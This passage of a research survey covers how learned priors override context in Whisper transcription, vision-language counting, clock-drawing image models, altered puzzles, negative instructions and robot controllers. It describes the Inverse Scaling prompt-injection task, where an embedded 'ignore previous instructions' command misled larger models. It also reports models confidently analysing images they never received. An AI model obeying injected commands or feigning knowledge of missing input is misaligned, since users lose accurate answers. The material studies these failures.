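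*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) suggests that mistaking noise for speech is not the main reason Whisper produces text for clips without speech. Whisper wrote something for 99.97% of 8,732 recordings of city sounds, while a recogniser called Conformer-CTC did so for only 13.52%. Conformer-CTC labels each short slice of audio and has a "blank" label for slices that add no text. Unlike Whisper, it does not choose each word based on the previous ones, so it has a much weaker language prior. The two systems also differ in their training data, so the difference in decoding may not explain the whole gap.

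As in translation, a wider beam search makes hallucinations more common. When Barański and colleagues added noise before or after real speech, the hallucination rate rose from 19.5% with a single candidate to 28.2% with a beam of five. The share of those hallucinations that contained a known stock phrase rose from 25% to 53%.

Whisper has a built-in filter that discards a segment if the model gives a high probability to "no speech" and a low average probability to the words it wrote. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter let through 87% of the non-speech clips in tests of large-v3. The prior is concentrated on a few phrases such as "thank you", so low confidence is an unreliable sign of hallucination here too.

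### Repairs and their cost on real speech

The simplest repair is to remove silence and noise before Whisper processes the audio. Barański and colleagues did this with Silero, a program that detects voices, on recordings that combined speech with noise. Whisper's word error rate fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. (This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.) Deleting repetitions and known stock phrases from the finished transcript instead lowered it to 17.1%, and doing both lowered it to 6.5%. Deleting stock phrases can also remove real speech, so Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off their list, although it was the most frequent hallucination.

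Other repairs change the network. Wang and colleagues switched off the decoder's attention heads one at a time and found three, out of 20 in each layer, that contributed most to the hallucinations. They first switched off all three. In a separate version, they instead retrained those heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts.

Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, as Wu, Liu and colleagues did for translation, and trained a classifier to identify the features that distinguished non-speech clips on which Whisper hallucinated from those on which it didn't. They then shifted a few of these features in the opposite direction as Whisper ran. With 25 features, the small version's hallucination rate fell from 72.63% to 14.11%. With 10 features in each of two layers, large-v3's rate fell from 86.88% to 27.33%.

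The table compares the three repairs of large-v3 on the same city sounds and shows their effect on word error rates for two sets of read English speech.

| Repair | Hallucination rate | Word errors, clear speech | Word errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads switched off | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% | 4.07% → 5.98% |
| Three heads retrained | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
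| Features shifted | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% |

The first two hallucination rates count any written output. The third counts only clips that pass Whisper's own filter, so it could have fallen partly because the "no speech" signal improved, even if the text did not change.

Shifting the features was much more damaging for Chinese. On one set of recordings, the share of wrong characters rose from 9.29% to 59.92% in large-v3 and from 21.96% to 79.01% in the small version. Part of this damage came from the autoencoder, which had probably never processed Chinese speech in training. Even without any shift, passing the encoder's values through it raised the error rate in large-v3 to 19%, averaged over layers.

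Retraining can also make a model worse at transcribing real speech. When Wang and colleagues retrained the entire decoder on non-speech audio, hallucinations almost disappeared, but the word error rate on real speech rose to 100%. Zolkepli found a milder version of this problem in a Malay adaptation of Whisper trained partly on non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech clips, but when someone actually spoke one of the usual stock phrases, it transcribed the phrase correctly only 41% of the time, compared with 70% for large-v3.

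Training on silence alone makes an empty transcript more likely for all audio, so it mainly changes the prior. Zolkepli added 22,845 synthetic recordings in which a voice actually speaks the stock phrases, to make the audio matter more. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these recordings. Adding them reduced invented words on real audio without voices in 31 pairs and improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32.

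In the best model, the rate of invented words fell from 61.9% to 2.4% on quiet room noise and from 99.9% to 47.8% on real recordings without voices. It transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases correctly. But its English word errors rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its accuracy across 58 languages fell moderately.

### Answers about a missing picture

A question about a missing image is the visual counterpart of silence. OpenAI tested this by removing the images from prompts. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that Claude wrote and Hetzscholdt published, reports that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time. GPT-5, also from 2025, did so 9% of the time. OpenAI lists the reasoning version of GPT-5 as o3's successor.

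There is no image, so faulty perception cannot be the cause. The answers come directly from the prior, p(y | x), and the model's fault is not reporting that the image is missing. The essay attributes this to training and tests that may reward a guess but never reward an admission of ignorance. The large drop in this behaviour from o3 to GPT-5 suggests that developers can train most of it away.

A model can also answer correctly from its prior. The Decoder reports that on medical image tests, models reached up to 99% of their usual accuracy using only the text of the questions. A high score on such a test therefore does not show that a model used the images. To test whether it did, researchers need images for which the expected answer is wrong.

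### One leg too many

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues made 1,392 such pictures. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. They then asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

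All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers matched the usual value. The illusions raised the mean, because their questions have two possible answers and the models scored close to chance on them. Without the illusions, the mean would be about 11%. Mean accuracy on animal legs was 2.12%. Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right for 100% of the originals and 25.11% of the altered pictures. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were systematically wrong on the altered pictures.

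Poor visual perception, rather than the prior, could explain many of these answers. A model that fails to detect a dog's fifth leg will count four, which is also the usual number. Some of the results support this explanation. The models did worse on small car logos (0.44%) than on larger shoe logos (17.57%), and worse on adjacent flag stripes than on separate stars. Models trained specifically to count reached 36%.

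When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of usual answers fell by more than half. They attribute this to the loss of cues that trigger the usual answer, but removing the background may also have made the legs easier to see. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture was a better test because it left the stripes unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, so at least a small part of the error comes from recognizing the subject.

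They also trained simple classifiers on the output of the models' vision encoders, which process the image before it reaches the language model. These classifiers got the leg counts right 95.26% of the time. Information about the extra leg therefore usually reaches the language model, which makes the prior the more likely cause of the errors on animals. The test does not prove that the language model can extract this information. It must also have used open models, because outsiders cannot examine the encoders of closed ones.

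One set of pictures had no familiar subject and showed grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the shapes in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers matched the pattern. The expectation that the cell will fit the pattern comes from the rest of the image, so the error is not prior override in the strict sense.

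### Blue strawberries

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its data set, Visual CounterFact, contains pictures of familiar objects with altered colours, such as a blue strawberry, or altered sizes, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry. When asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry?", three models with 7 billion parameters gave the altered colour 82–84% of the time, close to their 82–87% accuracy on the original pictures. On size questions, they were right 82–94% of the time for the altered pictures and 88–98% for the originals.

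The models had more trouble with "What color are most strawberries?", which requires general knowledge. LLaVA-Next's accuracy fell from 84% to 38% when the prompt included an altered picture. This is the opposite of prior override, because the model followed the picture even though the question was about strawberries in general. Within the network, the remembered colour was often stronger in earlier layers, but the colour in the picture became stronger in later ones.

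These results probably differ from those of Vo and colleagues because the visual evidence was stronger. A new colour covers the whole object, and Golovanevsky and colleagues showed each object on a white background, which should produce a large context shift. A fifth leg is a small detail in a busy scene, and noticing it requires a careful count. Model size may also contribute, since in the two model families where Vo and colleagues compared sizes, the larger models gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

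### Can a model see the leg after all?

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two causes. The prompt includes examples before the test question, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. For a three-legged peacock, the examples might be a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to detect legs, so if they correct its answer, it could probably detect them already.

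The tests covered leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, and the direction and position of objects. With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open model from Alibaba, rose by 27.2 points on pictures that contradicted expectation but only by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the unexpected pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture.

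The examples may have weakened the prior rather than made the models look more carefully. Many of them showed animals with unusual numbers of legs, which also made unusual counts more plausible. A weaker prior alone would raise accuracy on altered pictures and lower it on ordinary ones. For leg counts, accuracy on ordinary pictures did fall, by about 6 to 7 points in the two largest models, though Wang and colleagues attribute that loss to unreliable counting. Whether the examples weakened the prior or made the models look more carefully, the prior had been suppressing evidence that the models could use.

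A second test supports this without adding any examples. Wang and colleagues located the parts of the image representation that stood for the familiar subject, such as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them while it answered. Accuracy on leg counts rose from 40.9% to 58.8% in Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and by 14.2 points in Qwen3-VL 32B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less. Removing information should not improve how well a model perceives an image, so this is good evidence that the familiar subject itself causes many of the errors.

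Perception still limits counting accuracy. The examples helped less with four or five legs than with smaller numbers, and they did not reliably improve counts of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no familiar answer interferes.

Vo and colleagues had reported that examples in the prompt did not help, and that some reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid. They tested mostly closed models, while Wang and colleagues tested different ones. Wang and colleagues also balanced their examples across the possible answers and mixed altered pictures with ordinary ones, which may have made the task clearer.

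The problem persists in newer models, but to very different degrees. Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok 4. Among the open models in the 2026 study, Gemma 4 31B answered 75.2% of all questions correctly without examples and 86.6% with 16, while Qwen3.5 27B improved from 44.1% to 74.5%. These totals include ordinary pictures, so they are not comparable with the 17.05%.

### Clocks that show ten past ten

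Vo and colleagues encountered prior override in image generation while making their test pictures. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

Clocks make this effect measurable because the angles of the hands show whether a picture matches the requested time. Advertisements almost always show watches at 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026) measured the prior directly in *It's Always 10:10* by asking 52 image models for three identical clocks without specifying a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three showed 10:10.

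He then asked 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, using three kinds of prompt. The first gave the times in digits. The second described where each hand should point, such as the minute hand "exactly at the 7". The third added a simple drawing of the three dials to that description. AI readers that were not given the requested times recorded the position of every hand.

All three clocks were right in 34% of pictures when the models were given digits, 30% when they were given the description and 75% when they were given the drawing. Without the two models that could not accept a drawing, the figures for the other 18 were 38%, 33% and 75%. When the test was repeated on another platform with 12 of the models, the figures were 54%, 50% and 81%.

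The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Dials at 10:10 when no time requested (of 27) | Pictures right: digits (of 9) | Description (of 9) | Description and drawing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

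A strong default did not always prevent a model from following the prompt. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but it drew every requested time correctly when given digits, so the digits must have produced a large context shift. Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 and still got every picture wrong with text prompts, mainly because it could not turn the text into hand positions. MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every dial with all the text prompts, which is the clearest case of the prior overriding the prompt. Across the 20 models, 10:10 accounted for less than half (44%) of the wrong dials when the time was given in digits.

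The requested time sometimes affected the picture without moving the hands. In six pictures from a trial run, the model printed the requested time on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. To draw 2:35, a model has to convert the time into angles, placing the hour hand at 77.5 degrees from the top and the minute hand at 210 degrees. Captions in the training data seldom provide practice at this, since few of them are likely to mention the time on a clock, and most of the clocks show 10:10. A description in words requires the same conversion, which would explain why it worked no better than digits.

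A drawing already contains the angles, so the model can copy them. Copying was also the easier task for language models answering from documents.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the conversion from text is a weak point. Four older image models placed both clock hands within 6 degrees of the requested time in under 1% of pictures. Training one of these models to use special tokens that encode the two hands' angles raised the figure to 63–78%. But that training included clocks showing every hour of the day, so it must also have weakened the model's preference for 10:10.

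Cazzaniga's experiment has a similar uncertainty. Some models copied the drawing's plain style along with the angles, and a plain dial may be easier to draw correctly. He suggests repeating the test with a drawing that has no hands, to show how much of the gain comes from the style. Words can also be enough, since Sunburst and its sister model Flare drew every requested time from text alone. OpenAI announced both models in September 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*.

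The wording of a prompt can also weaken the prior. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on scenes that follow altered laws of nature. Every model scored lower on these than on ordinary scenes, even when the prompt stated exactly what the picture should show. Scores improved when the prompt described a familiar thing instead of naming it. Blocking the "peacock" part of an image had a similar effect on leg counts. In both cases, the model lost the cue that identified the familiar subject but kept the information it needed for the task.

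## Instructions and altered puzzles: reverting to the familiar version

An image model that draws 10:10 instead of 2:35 may be unable to convert the time into hand positions. Inability is a less plausible explanation for failures on MemoTrap, where a language model asked to end "Better late than" with "early" only has to copy a word from the prompt. Models wrote "never" because they had learned the proverb.

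### Why size hurt in one test and helped in another

MemoTrap was a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 submissions. In three of the winning tasks, a simple instruction conflicts with familiar text.

In one MemoTrap item, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". The test compares the probability of "heavy" with that of the usual ending, "fonder". In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". In Redefine, the model is given a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462, and must then give the first digit of π. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every item they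 sampled from these three tasks.

On MemoTrap, accuracy fell steadily as models got larger in most model families. Two families recovered slightly at the largest sizes but still ended below chance, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. In two families, training the models to follow instructions strengthened this trend.

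Experiments with flipped labels gave the opposite result. The prompt contains examples with reversed labels, such as favourable reviews marked "negative", and the model then labels a new case. Accuracy is measured against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score far below 50%. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models scored that low, while small models' scores barely fell. GPT-3 models dropped to the level of guessing but no further.

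Small models still had trouble with this task two years later. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), about half of their predictions on film reviews followed the inverted labels, no better than chance.

Both results make sense if a larger model has a stronger prior and also extracts more from its context. Which of the two grows faster depends on the task. The table gives invented log-odds to show how this could work.

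| Test and model | Prior for the familiar answer | Context shift towards the requested answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, small model | 3.0 | 3.5 | Requested answer, by 0.5 |
| MemoTrap, large model | 8.5 | 6.0 | Familiar answer, by 2.5 |
| Flipped labels, small model | 3.0 | 1.6 | Familiar answer, by 1.4 |
| Flipped labels, large model | 4.0 | 6.4 | Requested answer, by 2.4 |

In this example, the large model responds more strongly to the MemoTrap instruction than the small one does, but it has also memorised the quote much better. A famous quote is one exact string that a large model can memorise almost perfectly, and only one instruction opposes it. With flipped labels, many consistent examples oppose a prior about the general meaning of a word.

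*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) explains flipped-label learning as Bayesian updating with a Dirichlet distribution, in which the prior acts as a count of earlier observations. If training is worth nine observations of the usual label and one of the reverse, 16 reversed examples bring the count to 9 usual and 17 reversed. A single instruction is much less likely to outweigh a quote the model learned from thousands of texts.

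These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Model size was not the only influence on their results. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels, and that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

MemoTrap tests single words. Later studies alter whole puzzles so that the well-known solution no longer applies.

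*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers become obvious. In the original version of one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, and proving this requires some mathematics. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and the whole population ends up maroon.

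Every model did worse on the easy puzzles than on the originals. To find out why, Malek and colleagues read the solutions and counted those that contained assumptions or steps wrongly carried over from the original. They also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change teams. The table shows six of the models, with no count of carried-over material for o3 and R1, which often gave only a final answer.

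| Model | Original, % correct (97) | Easy version, % correct (97) | Solutions with leaked material (of 97) | Easy version, % correct (64) | New setting, % correct (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 76 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 41 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 38 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | – | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 34 | 55 | 66 |
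| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | – | 75 | 80 |

In 22 of its 97 solutions, o1 gave a wrong answer by reproducing the original solution almost exactly. Material carried over from the original solution did not always lead to a wrong answer. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 used the original puzzle's proof technique to reach the correct answer, "yes".

Putting the puzzles in new settings raised every model's score by 5 to 19 percentage points. So the models could do the reasoning for some of the puzzles they had failed, and the familiar wording was part of the problem. But o1 still failed 41% of the puzzles in new settings. Some of those failures must have other causes, unless the new versions still resembled the originals closely enough to trigger the old solutions.

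*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 new variants of them. The models' scores on the originals were almost perfect. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that memory causes these errors. It uses 30 pairs of riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

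The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them compared with 50.5% of the originals. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model invented a trick where a literal answer was enough.

To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Each step up in this measure multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. General weakness at riddles would not explain this pattern, because it would have lowered both scores.

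The drop in accuracy on the altered riddles varied widely between models. It was largest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered the large majority of altered riddles literally. Every other model answered more than a third of them as if they contained a trick. Learning from text therefore does not inevitably lead to frequent errors of this kind, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so the scores may not reflect how people use these models on hard problems. There are no comparable results yet for the leading models of late 2026.

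### Does reasoning help?

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that extended reasoning can make the problem worse. They used 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One alters the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits and its descendants keep breeding, by stating that the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and gave the Fibonacci solution.

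A model might also fail such a puzzle because it misread the condition. To exclude those cases, Jang and colleagues had another language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution took account of the altered problem. They then calculated accuracy for only the solutions that passed. (This check was lenient, since one step resembling the correct solution was enough.)

On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B's accuracy by this measure fell from 74.3% with reasoning off to 38.3% with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 80.0% to 65.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed.

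In wrong answers, the reasoning grew more similar to the original solution as it went on. This resembles how the translation model had to continue from its own words, "Do not drive". Once a reasoning model has written that the rabbits are temporarily infertile, the Fibonacci sequence is a natural continuation, whatever the prompt contains.

Shortening the model's reasoning is a poor remedy. When Jang and colleagues limited Qwen3-32B to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy on altered competition problems rose from 33% to 54%, but accuracy on the originals fell from 75% to 31%.

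The mathematics results are less reliable than the puzzle results because some of the reference answers are wrong. One includes x = −1 as a solution to an equation whose denominator is zero at that value, so a model that correctly left it out would be marked wrong.

Other studies found that reasoning models did better. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found 48 variants that o3 solved and GPT-4o did not, and only 3 with the opposite result. Malek and colleagues also found that most reasoning models scored higher on easy puzzles. These studies compared different models, though, and o3 differs from GPT-4o in more than its use of reasoning. Several of Jang's comparisons switch reasoning on and off in the same model, which isolates its effect better. A long chain of reasoning can help a model detect an unusual condition, but it can also produce a justification for ignoring it.

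### Is the altered puzzle just a typing error?

A model that answers the original puzzle may have interpreted the user's request reasonably. Suppose that among people who type out the cowboy riddle, five write the wrong day by accident for every one who changes it on purpose. A reader who knows the riddle and sees the altered version should then put the odds at 5 to 1 that the writer meant the original. Reasoning models sometimes give this justification, and Jang and colleagues found that they often attributed an unusual condition to a typing error or a mistranslation.

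This objection applies especially to the chameleon puzzle, because changing 13 to 15 looks like a slip. A model would do better on the football version whether the familiar text had been overriding the prompt or the model had been correcting a supposed mistake, so that version does not show which explanation is right.

The human results are weaker evidence than they seem. People usually took the altered riddles literally, but Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the original riddle. Someone who has never heard the original has no reason to suspect a mistake in the altered version.

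Designs in which the prompt makes the change explicit are more convincing. A request for a quote ending in "heavy" is unlikely to be a mistake, and so is the phrase "permanently infertile". One of Jang's prompts stated that the problem was *not* the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Jang and colleagues also tested the objection by adding a statement that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow the instructions as written. Depending on the statement's wording, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 33% to between 38% and 45% on altered competition problems, and from 35% to between 38% and 47% on the other mathematics problems. The margins of error were about 6 to 8 points. The model probably failed some problems because it suspected typing errors, but most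 of the failures remained when the prompt said there were none. The faulty reference answers account for an unknown share of those remaining failures.

To limit ambiguity in their puzzles, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed the wording if a model found an unintended but valid answer, and they turned 43 open questions into narrower ones. In one variant, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting any fur wet, although it is a hot, rainy day and its owner is soaked. The narrower question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. Because the question states both possibilities, it is harder to argue that the user meant the familiar answer, a frozen river.

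Even when a change to a familiar puzzle is likely to be a typing error, a helpful answer would mention it. Malek and colleagues found solutions that reproduced the original without acknowledging any difference. But the prompt in the riddle study discouraged such remarks by asking for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation.

### Telling a model what not to write

A prohibition such as "do not say Paris" also conflicts with a likely output, with the added difficulty that it names the word the model should avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 2,500 prompts that each have one natural completion, such as "Spill the" (beans) and "The capital of France is" (Paris). Each prompt asked for a one-word answer, with or without a ban on the natural word.

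Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the natural word without the ban, and then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban. The model used the banned word in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. A fitted curve summarises the trend:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

This gives about 5% at P₀ = 0 and 45% at P₀ = 1. The curve predicts average rates well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

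Much of that variation comes from differences in the context shift. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, Rana compared failures, where the model's most probable answer broke the ban, with successes, where it didn't. Without the ban, the start of the natural word had an average probability of 0.94 in the failures and 0.93 in the successes. The ban lowered these to 0.86 and 0.22. In log-odds calculated from these averages, the shift away from the word was about 0.9 in the failures and 3.9 in the successes. So a strong prior made failure more likely overall, but did not determine which of these prompts failed. Some gap between the two shifts is inevitable, because Rana defined failure by the model's answer under the ban.

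The model paid more attention to the banned word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. This attention pattern therefore cannot explain why the ban failed, contrary to the popular explanation that naming a word draws the model's attention to it. An analysis of failures alone would have made the pattern look like the cause.

A more informative sign was whether the ban *raised* the probability of the banned word, which happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Naming a word can therefore backfire, but in most failures the ban either reduced the word's probability too little or had almost no effect. Rana suggests leaving the word out of the instruction, for example by banning all city names instead of "Paris", but did not test this.

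If a prompt asks for the capital of France in one word and bans "Paris", no answer is both correct and permitted. Some violations may therefore occur because the model puts correctness ahead of the ban. Banning the usual ending of "Spill the" is a fairer test, because other endings are unusual but not false.

### Other reasons for disobeying an instruction

As with documents, if the model gives the same wrong answer without the instruction, the answer probably comes from the prior. Other failures have different causes.

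Models can also fail because a task is long. Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often several words occur in a passage. o1 made almost no errors on short passages, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in much longer ones. Such a question has no familiar wrong answer to revert to, but each step has a small chance of error, and a longer task has more steps.

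A model may also disobey an instruction because the prompt contains a second one. In an Inverse Scaling task called Prompt Injection, the model has to capitalise sentences and ignore any commands in them. One sentence tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. Beyond a certain size, models became more likely to obey that command. McKenzie and colleagues group this task with MemoTrap under "strong prior", but both instructions are in the prompt, so the model is following the wrong part of its context. A method that strengthens the influence of the whole context could make the error worse.

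The prompt can also establish its own pattern. In another prize task, the model has to continue "A, B, A, B, A" with an unexpected letter. Almost every model chose B. The expectation of a B comes mainly from the preceding letters, just as the expectation in the image grids came mainly from the cells that followed the pattern.

A model that lacks a skill can look much like one whose prior overrides its input. In one question, the model must pick what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models guessed, while many larger ones chose "dog". McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these larger models had learned to connect beagles with dogs but could not yet handle the negation. If so, accuracy should improve again once models can also handle negation. It did in one GPT-3 series, but most model families showed no such recovery on MemoTrap.

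### Robots that repeat the trained action

It is easier to tell a failure to follow an instruction from a lack of skill in robots, because researchers can record both which object the robot reaches for and whether it completes the task. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which are robot controllers built on video generators. These models predict both how a scene will change and how the robot should move. The context is the instruction, and the prior is what the robot tends to do in a given scene, whatever the instruction.

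One benchmark places a robot in a scene from its training but gives it an instruction for a different action. The controller OpenWAM performed the requested action in 5.1% of trials and the action it had learned for that scene in 80.9%. It succeeded 94.0% of the time on the original tasks, so it could handle objects, but changing the instruction usually didn't change its action.

Ji and colleagues propose that two signals compete inside the network. Suppose that a scene contains objects A and B, and that the robot habitually takes B. In their account, the network's representation of each object contains its appearance, v. It also contains a prior signal P on the habitual object and an instruction signal I on the requested one:

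| Instruction | Representation of A | Representation of B |
|---|---|---|
| "Take A" | v_A + I | v_B + P |
| "Take B" | v_A | v_B + P + I |

Subtracting B's representation from A's gives v_A − v_B − P + I under the first instruction and v_A − v_B − P − I under the second. Half the difference between these two results is I, so the researchers can isolate the instruction signal by giving the network the same picture with two instructions.

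They then changed the signals while the robot was operating, without retraining it. On a set of picking tasks, adding 32 times the instruction signal to the requested object raised the success rate from 3.8% to 53.0%. The robot reached for the correct object in 80.0% of trials, up from 7.0%. The network must therefore have already represented the instruction, but too weakly to determine the action. In trials where the robot reached for the correct object but did not finish the task, it failed in execution.

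In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues moved the prior signal from the habitual object to the requested one, which raised success to 50.8%. This result is harder to interpret because the average of the two subtractions is v_A − v_B − P, so P cannot be separated from the difference in appearance. The change may have worked partly by making the network process the requested object as if it looked like the habitual one. Averaging over many scenes, as they did, should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

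The same distinction between choosing an object and handling it appeared after the controllers were trained to identify the requested object in a picture. In one simulated picking test, a controller called LingBot-VA reached for the correct object in 88.4% of trials, up from 10.0% before the training, but completed only 34.8% of the tasks.

They also tested the controllers on a real robot whose training demonstrations showed it pressing only a red button. When instructed to press the green or blue button, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA each failed all ten trials. After the additional training, both succeeded in all ten, although their training still included no demonstrations with either button.

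## How the network combines stored knowledge with context

The robot controllers represented the new instruction but usually repeated the trained action. Researchers examine individual parts of a network to find where this kind of input loses its influence. They mostly study small language models as they complete a one-sentence fact.

A language model keeps a vector for each token and updates it through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Feed-forward layers appear to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Both kinds of component add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream:

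new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

At the end, a fixed matrix turns the total at the last position into logits. Apart from a final rescaling, the log-odds between two answers is therefore the sum of contributions from all the components. For example, if some components add 7 to the log-odds of "London" over "Paris" and others subtract 5, the log-odds is 2, which makes "London" about seven times as likely as "Paris".

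Applying the same matrix at an earlier layer gives a rough idea of which word the network would predict at that stage. This method, the logit lens, only observes the network, as relevance propagation does, whereas causal tests change something inside it. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, save a component's output from the first run and insert it into the second. If the second answer changes to match the first, that output is enough to cause the change. In ablation, they remove a component's output, usually by setting it to zero. If the answer changes, the original answer depended on that component.

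### One prompt with a false premise

Two studies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, together suggest how a network processes a prompt that contradicts what it has learned, such as "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is". *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses 10,000 prompts of this kind, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examines how the model recalls capitals.

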